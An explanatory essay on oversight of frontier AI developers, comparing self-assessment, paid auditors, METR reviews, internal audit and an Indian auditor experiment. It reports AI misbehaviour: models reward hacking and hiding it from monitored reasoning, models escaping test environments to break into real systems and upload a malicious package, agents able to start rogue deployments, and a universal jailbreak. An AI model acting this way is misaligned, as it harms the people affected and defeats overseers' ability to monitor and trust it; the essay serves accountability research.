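# Who should review AI developers: independent auditors, outside critics, affected communities and the developers themselves

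## Who checks an AI developer's work today

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the group changes as the technology advances.

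AI developers do most of the checking of their own work, which is usually called self-assessment. Their staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, write up the results and decide whether the model is safe enough to use and sell. Outsiders examine the models too, but most of those who see anything confidential do so at the developer's invitation. Brundage and colleagues note that such access usually depends on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer has considerable influence over the timing and scope of the review and the publication of its findings.

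### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, code and images, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Before the public gets the model, staff usually use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successors. Finally, the company releases the model in a chatbot or through an API, which lets other companies' software use it. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use only.

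AI models can pose risks while developers are using them internally, and a check done only at release comes too late for those risks. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make one highly robust.

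Developers write three main kinds of safety document. They write the first, a safety framework, before any particular model. In it, the company lists the abilities it considers dangerous, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and sets out what it will do if a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a typical two-stage procedure. Internal teams first test whether a model crosses a threshold for one of these abilities. If it does, they add safeguards, measure how well these work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

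When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card with test results, known faults and safeguards, often including a few findings from outside testers. A risk report is broader and presents the developer's argument, with evidence, that the danger from its models stands at a stated level. Anthropic publishes risk reports periodically, and the one for August 2026 was 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi took it as moderately good news, on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which an ordinary reader has no way to test.

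### Evaluation, red-teaming, review and audit

Suppose a developer claims in a system card that its new model will not help a beginner make a dangerous virus. People could check that claim in four ways.

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do. Here an evaluator might ask the model several hundred laboratory questions and score the answers. *Red-teaming* is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail. Testers might pose as students or split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts, as a malicious user might. In a *review*, an expert reads the developer's tests and reasoning and judges whether the conclusion follows from them. An *audit* checks the claim, or the company's practices, against a stated standard, using evidence that the public cannot see. An auditor would ask for the test logs, check that the model on sale is the one the company tested, and interview the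 people who approved it.

A reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development (R&D) was very low. Its evidence included an internal survey about use of Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and thought that the survey showed little, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, but it agreed because of evidence that came in after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

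Full audits are still rare, partly because there are few standards to audit against. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the field lacks technical standards even for testing capabilities, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels.

Who does the checking also matters. Suppose three equally skilled teams red-team the virus claim, and none of them gets past the model's refusals.

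The developer's own staff know the model best and can probe it at any point in training. But their employer loses money if they find a problem that delays the launch.

A contractor is less involved in a model's launch than the developer's own staff, but it has an interest in keeping the developer as a client. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

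A body that the developer did not choose does not have to please it as a client. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, marked "no company involvement". Without the company's help, though, a tester can normally test only what the company has released.

So when a review finds no problems, the reason to doubt it depends on who did the review. Readers may wonder whether the company would have published a bad result from its own staff, what a contractor's contract allowed it to publish, or whether an uninvited body saw enough to find a problem.

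### The outside reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, as Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported, while questions persisted about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The pool is small. By the Frontier Model Forum's account, few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. The people who look at developers from outside fall into roughly six groups:

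- Non-profit evaluators specialise in dangerous abilities and behaviour. METR concentrates on what models can do without human help, and Apollo Research on whether they deceive the people in charge of them. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access to models and free usage.
- Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release.
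- Commercial assessors such as Accenture do the work for a fee.
- Academics study released models, design new tests and look for flaws in the old ones.
- Campaign groups hand out grades that nobody asked them for. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework and, in the same table, told it to reverse a retreat from its earlier commitments on pausing.
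- Members of the public find faults by using the products, or by living with decisions that others make with them. A job applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejects knows something that no laboratory test would have turned up.

### "Marking their own homework"

Critics of self-assessment often describe it as people "marking their own homework". In the AI debate, the phrase goes back to a speech that Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, gave at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before a global summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) complained that only the developers were testing the safety of AI and said "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". His reasons were that the developers did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that they had an incentive to build the best models fastest. His remedy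 was a state body, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), because he thought only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also said the government would not rush to regulate.

That last part drew criticism. In a reaction that the Science Media Centre published, one expert said Sunak rejected self-marking "yet seems content to continue to allow this to happen anyway", with no mechanism to limit the harm that testing might reveal. In the Morning Star, Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, liked the phrase but wanted well-resourced national supervisors with democratic accountability. In the same paper, Mary Towers of the Trades Union Congress objected that AI was already helping to decide who gets hired and fired, and that Sunak had not mentioned it. A better laboratory would not have answered Jung, whose complaint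 was about power, or Towers, whose concern was the people subject to those decisions.

The American version of the phrase, "grading their own homework", spread with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on 15 January 2026. Its founder, Miles Brundage, had spent seven years at OpenAI. He told Kahn that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). AVERI promotes audits and works on standards for them, but does not aim to sell audits.

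Unlike Sunak, Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, because they doubt that governments alone will have the skill and speed. They also want another body to supervise the auditors. A first standard for outside evaluators, AEF-1, already covers their independence, access and transparency. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and says he wants a gold one. The same post discloses that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, have offered AVERI free use of their models. The favour is small, but it suggests how hard it is to work in this field without owing the developers anything.

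### Three questions to ask of any arrangement

A state laboratory, a paid auditor and a trade union are very different reviewers, but they can be compared by who chooses them, what they can see, and what must happen after their review.

Outside evaluators' access to a developer varies a lot, even for one evaluator in one year. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, mostly from information that Anthropic supplied. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the company's document alone. In October, Anthropic, which had signed a White House accord on outside evaluation, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)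 followed three weeks later.

| Work in 2026 | What the reviewers saw | Who controlled the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR, pilot at four developers, February to March | The most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and a wide range of company information | Companies could redact their own non-public information or leave without notice; they had no right to approve the report |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview, ten business days of API access | Anthropic could edit METR's draft; METR signed off the final text |
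| Jurkovic and colleagues, misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact; it made no redactions, and METR changed minor wording |
| METR, R&D acceleration, November | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

The four rows hardly differ on who chooses, since each developer had agreed to let METR in. METR admits that this arrangement has a drawback. Its work depends on good relations with the companies, and in the pilot it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings.

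The public does not always learn more when a reviewer gets more access. In the November assessment, METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore cannot check much of the basis for those conclusions.

Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer often has no obligation to act on a review's findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Such a finding may lead to new precautions or may only be published, depending on whether anyone can require the developer to respond.

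### Five levels of effect

Reviews also differ in how far their effects reach, and people can easily mistake a small effect for a large one. From the least far-reaching effect to the most, a review can change the wording of a document, a test, a safeguard, a release decision, or the actual harm that occurs.

A review can change the wording of a report without changing the model it describes. For example, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text of the February 2026 Risk Report in response to METR's review. A revision like that gives readers a more accurate account.

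A review reaches a *test* when the developer changes how it gathers evidence. In the same review, METR recommended that Anthropic's internal surveys use a bigger sample, different framing and finer answer options. The review would reach this level if Anthropic made those changes in its next survey.

Outside testing has led developers to change their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues describe cases in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release and the developers then dealt with them. These cases are better evidence of influence than revised paragraphs, though they don't show how many people would otherwise have run into the problems.

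A review affects a *release decision* when the company delays, restricts or cancels a launch because of what the reviewer found. For example, the developer might hold back the imaginary model for a month because outside red-teamers got usable virus instructions out of it.

*Actual harm* is what work at the other four levels is meant to reduce. Brundage, speaking to Kahn, compared AI audits with the independent laboratory tests that keep vacuum-cleaner batteries from catching fire. The number of fires is a better measure of those tests' success than the number of certificates issued. An equivalent count is much harder for AI. Anyone can compare two versions of a risk report, but nobody can release the same model both with and without the reviewer's fixes and count how many people are harmed in each case.

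## Self-assessment: what insiders know and why outsiders doubt them

Critics of self-assessment don't need to accuse anyone of lying. Their argument concerns incentives and evidence, and it has four steps:

1. A developer gains when its staff find its model safe.
2. Those staff depend on the developer for their pay and careers.
3. People outside the company cannot see the evidence behind the finding.
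4. Therefore a favourable finding tells outsiders little about whether the model is safe.

Defenders of the developers can object to every step, and some of the objections are good.

### Money, careers and hidden evidence

A developer assessing its own model has a financial interest in the result, since an unfavourable finding can delay sales by months. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Any other conclusion could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that outside critics found it hard to reconcile Anthropic's dire warnings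 about AI with its plans for an enormous stock-market listing.

But a developer also loses if it wrongly calls a model safe. A model that breaks into a stranger's server can bring lawsuits and drive customers away. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under the pressure. Fear of being caught probably restrains developers where customers would notice a fault within weeks. It is a weaker restraint against rare catastrophes, because the developer earns the revenue now and other people would bear much of the damage later. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher cites, argue that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns, which would mean that sincere founders are not enough.

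Employees who want to stop a launch have to disagree with the people who decide their pay. But many of them took the job because they fear the technology, and a developer can ask staff who did not write an assessment to criticise it. Anthropic did this in 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the argument under their own names. According to Anthropic (2025), its internal Stress-Testing Team saw all the text the company removed from the public version and could comment on the removals. The company's leaders still have the final say when employees disagree.

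Even a government can lack the evidence it needs to check a developer's claims. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert red-teaming, found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards across the board. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

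Developers can fairly answer that they publish a great deal and that some of what they hold back would help criminals, but they also choose how much to publish and when. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published its safety document for the model in April 2025, weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert called the document "meager".

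An outsider learns less from a favourable finding the more often the developer would publish one about a dangerous model. Suppose an outsider starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is dangerous, and the developer declares 99% of its safe models safe, but also 90% of its dangerous ones, because of weak tests or commercial pressure. After a declaration of safety, the outsider should still put the chance of danger at about 9%. If the developer passed only 20% of its dangerous models, the same declaration would lower the chance to about 2%. The two developers' reports could look identical, and the outsider usually can't tell which kind of developer wrote a given report. Favourable findings may still be true, but outsiders have trouble judging how much weight to give them.

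### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

Gallagher, a critic of self-assessment, concedes that there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep pace.

Insiders can also reach evidence that an outsider might not know exists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

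To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. An outside evaluator who could only send questions to the model could not have done this review. But Anthropic's staff had full access throughout and still took eleven months to find the gap.

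Staff can act fast once they know about a problem. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the access route the same day.

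Employees can also intervene before a model reaches the public, by stopping a training run or refusing to let colleagues use a new model for research. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, and that current outside reviews mostly miss the risks from models that companies use internally before release. A developer's own staff can also open a log without first negotiating a confidentiality agreement, whereas an outsider has to agree with the developer on who may see what, and who may publish it, before starting work.

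### When developers publish bad news

Bad news from a developer is more credible than good news. In the invented case above, the developer that passes 90% of its dangerous models hardly ever reports danger in a safe one, so a report of danger should raise the outsider's estimate from 10% to just over half. Findings that a developer publishes against its own interest are therefore a useful test of self-assessment, and developers published several in 2026.

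*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training error at Google involving reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without properly doing the task. Google had meant to penalise the shortcuts, but the penalty accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty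 caused the model to mention hacking less.

Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, because they had no access to the training run or its records. Admitting it did Google little harm, though, because the run was small and the result supports Google's existing policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

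Anthropic's admission in August 2026 concerned the safety of its current models. It raised its rating of the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model acting in ways that a reasonable person who understood the situation would find clearly objectionable, from "very low" to "low". In the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic divides this risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each part, it considers three quantities:

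risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent

Zvi agrees that the sum is correct as accounting but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but it chose "low" because its models' behaviour in recent cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Senior people argued on both sides. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR later reviewed this part of the report from outside the company.

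In these evaluations, Anthropic had switched off its models' cyber safeguards to test their hacking skills, and a misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment gave the models access to the real internet. They broke into real computer systems in three incidents. Zvi, who counts 141,006 cases of unintended internet access, points out that Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. Zvi asks whether staff who missed this would notice the subtler misbehaviour that the August report treats as unlikely. Anthropic later examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software, and conceded that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

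Despite the higher rating, Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, though it planned to keep one powerful internal model unreleased, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic called the incidents a failure of operational security and described changes it had made in response over the previous month.

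Anthropic also corrected an earlier assessment. Its first Risk Report, from February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", although the classifiers were off on those platforms at the time. Anthropic now rates the risk from its models that February as low, not very low as it first published. In October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious misbehaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request.

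Self-assessment does not always flatter the company, but readers see only the bad news that a developer decides to publish. For the August report, Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. In its review, the model wrote that the misalignment section was largely faithful, but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed the whole account of an incident it considered among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not publish the account of the incident.

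### How an internal audit would work

Asking a colleague, or a Claude model, to read a draft is an informal check. Banks, listed companies and public bodies use a more formal one called internal audit, in which a permanent team examines how the organisation manages its risks and reports to the board of directors. Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier developer could adopt internal audit.

The head of the team, the chief audit executive, answers to the board, so the managers who want to launch a model do not supervise the people checking it. The executive studies the company, ranks its risks, lists everything the team could audit, and proposes a plan for the coming months. Once the board approves the plan, the team carries out the audits and reports back. The team chooses what to audit by the size of the risk and does not have to wait for a manager to request a review.

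Gomez and colleagues divide auditing into three levels. In a *model-level* audit, auditors might check whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model does. A *system-level* audit covers the controls around the model, such as logging, access and protection against theft. In a *governance-level* audit, auditors ask who can approve a launch and who can override an objection. Model-level audits get closest to the source of the danger, but they are expensive, delay releases and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper and stay current for longer, but a company could pass one and still have a dangerous model.

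A system-level audit should catch faults like Anthropic's classifier gap. An auditor could list every route people use to reach the models, then send a forbidden request through each one to see whether the classifier blocks it and the log records it. The list would include the contractor platforms even if the safety team had never thought of them as a risk.

To get faults fixed, an ordinary internal audit team agrees on a remedy and a deadline with the manager responsible, checks later whether the remedy works, and tells the board about anything overdue. For the classifiers, that check would mean sending the forbidden requests again after the repair. The board can still decide to leave a fault unfixed, but it has to do so knowingly.

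The company can staff the team itself, hire an outside firm, or put its own chief audit executive in charge of outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues think the mixed arrangement gives more flexibility over who sees sensitive information. In-house staff pose less of a security risk, but outsiders may doubt their independence more. The auditors also need evidence ranging from policies and staff interviews to code and model logs. Leaks of more technical material could do more damage, so a company might let the auditors see it only in a closed environment or for a limited time.

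As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' overall governance or whether they complied with their own safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance, but lets them choose how. An internal audit would give some protection to staff who deliver unwelcome findings. It would do less for the public, since the findings go to the board and the company still pays the auditors. The board may also not want to hear the findings if it shares the founders' hurry.

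### Promises that outsiders could check

Outsiders can also compare a developer's public promises with its public record. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments covered matters such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

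The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did especially badly on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The three indicators on this topic covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average was 17%, or about 8 of the 48 available points, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

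Wang and colleagues scored disclosure, so their study is better evidence that outsiders lack the information they need. It does not establish that 11 companies left their models unprotected. A company may sensibly keep quiet about how it detects spies, most of the commitments did not oblige the companies to publish anything, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. But more than a year after most of the companies had signed, a careful reader of their documents often could not tell whether they had kept their commitments, because nobody had set up a way to monitor them.

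The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to developers' safety policies and departures from them. Gallagher, writing for the group, presents cases from four companies. The most instructive is the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project reads OpenAI's safety framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

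OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. Zvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards may never come into force, because the company says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. No independent body could settle the matter before the model went on sale.

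The Midas Project's other cases vary in strength:

- xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. This is the clearest breach of the four, because the limit was a number.
- Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. In February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then that it had also run additional ones. Gallagher suspects that the update was really an unannounced new model, since Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, but does not prove it.
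- Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. It did this openly, so it weakened a promise where xAI broke one.

These cases show that a developer under commercial pressure can interpret its own rule generously or replace it, and that outsiders can do little more than complain. Because a watchdog looks for violations, the cases can't be used to estimate how often developers keep their promises.

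### What a developer's word can establish

A developer's own report can establish that a fault exists. When Anthropic admits that its bioweapon filters were off for eleven months, readers can believe it without an auditor. Publishing an assessment also lets outsiders hold the company to what it said, as when Anthropic had to correct its February rating.

A developer's own account cannot establish that it has found all the important faults, because its staff test only for the dangers they have thought of, with the tests that exist at the time. Cheng points out that nobody knew at Gemini 3.1 Pro's release that it is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, because the benchmark did not yet exist. This ability makes the reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. Anthropic similarly took its classifier gap as a sign of "an increased likelihood of other,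 similar issues unknown to us". Outside reviewers also have blind spots, but they are less likely to have exactly the same ones as the developer.

A company's word also cannot settle whether its standards are strict enough. Anthropic used to set its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons at AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. By its August 2026 risk report, it had changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said in that report that its models may significantly help people trying to make these weapons but do not meet the new threshold. Zvi considers the new wording reasonable for the main scenario but worries about dangers outside it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's own governance, can request an external review of the risk reports but had not done so when the August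 report came out.

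## What makes a reviewer independent

An outside review of a developer's risk report is of little use if the reviewer isn't free to disagree with the developer. That freedom depends on five things: who selects the reviewer, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls what the reviewer publishes, and whether future work or access depends on pleasing the company. The company's influence over even one of these can be enough to make the reviewer give way.

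### Selection, pay, scope, publication and future access

Under the voluntary arrangements of 2026, developers usually pick their own reviewers. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) saw this as a problem at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer with several candidates can choose the one least likely to find fault, without asking anyone to be lenient. It can also turn a reviewer away. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's institute for testing. The institute does not depend on developers' fees, but its financial independence did not give it access to the model.

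According to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Elon Musk proposed in September that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, and a former adviser to President Trump wanted the programmer John Carmack to step in. A rival lab would have no client to please, but it would gain from finding fault, and no developer would willingly show a competitor how it trains its models.

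It is hard to judge whether Accenture is financially independent of Anthropic. In October 2026 Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. A month earlier it had agreed to pay Accenture to evaluate it. That agreement is compatible with the standard if Anthropic's fees are small compared with Accenture's other income, which seems likely for a firm with clients in many industries. But a specialist unit called Faculty leads the work, and its managers may care about this contract far more than the parent company does. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits somewhat if they trust the technology, whoever pays for the evaluation.

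A developer can influence a review's scope without dictating it. In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and decided for itself which dangers to assess. It did not assess whether the model would sabotage work inside OpenAI, partly because a convincing assessment might have required much closer collaboration with the developer. METR also had little time. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

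A review's scope is not necessarily better when someone other than the company sets it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

The company has *editorial control* if it can change, cut or block what the reviewer publishes. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a hard case here too, because OpenAI had this power and, by METR's account, did not abuse it. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, with an informal understanding on both sides that OpenAI was checking for confidential information. METR changed none of its conclusions, and it could publish anything that relied only on access that had since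 become public. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

That warning was justified, because an evaluator that knows the company has a veto may soften a sentence before the company sees it, and then neither side has anything to report. METR still thought it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks, and it valued the pilot as a way to try out third-party evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

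The fifth part, future access, is the hardest for METR itself. METR takes no money from frontier developers, so an angry company cannot cut its income, but the company can decline to invite it back. METR's most valuable work depends on seeing models and records that the public cannot. That dependence makes it hard to interpret METR's admission that it sometimes left unflattering claims out of its 2026 pilot report. Any careful evaluator drops claims it cannot defend well, but readers can't tell whether METR would have dropped an equally weak flattering claim.

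Closer access gives an evaluator more to lose. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team now works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. The team could not do this work without Anthropic's cooperation.

### What an honest report costs

A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows why auditors who depend on their clients need more than good intentions.

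Suppose an auditor earns 1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If it reports a serious problem, it has a 50% chance of losing the client. The expected cost of honesty is:

0.5 × 5 years × 1 million a year = 2.5 million

Now suppose that the auditor files a false clean report instead, and that somebody catches such reports 5% of the time. Honesty pays only if the expected penalty is larger than the cost of being honest:

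0.05 × penalty > 2.5 million, so the penalty must exceed 50 million

That is ten times the total the auditor would have earned from the client. Lost business can serve as the penalty instead of a fine, since an auditor caught lying may also lose its other clients. An auditor that lost ten clients like this one would lose 50 million in fees, which is roughly enough to keep it honest. This is the usual argument that auditors stay honest to protect their reputations. It works less well for AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to audit.

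Changing the other numbers is often easier than raising the penalty. If checks caught 20% of false reports instead of 5%, the necessary penalty would fall from 50 million to 12.5 million. If the chance of losing the client also fell from 50% to 10%, a penalty of 2.5 million would be enough. And if the client could not drop the auditor or reduce its income, the auditor would lose no fees by reporting honestly.

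The calculation leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many people honest even when they would benefit from lying. It also treats a report as either true or false. An evaluator that writes "low risk" when it thinks the risk is "low to moderate" has almost no chance of being caught, so no penalty will deter it much.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In a two-year field experiment, economists tested what happens when clients lose this hold over their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

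Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict, since audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

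Everybody involved thought the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants that reported a price had paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system, with four changes:

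1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

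Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some of the plants under the old system, so that the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

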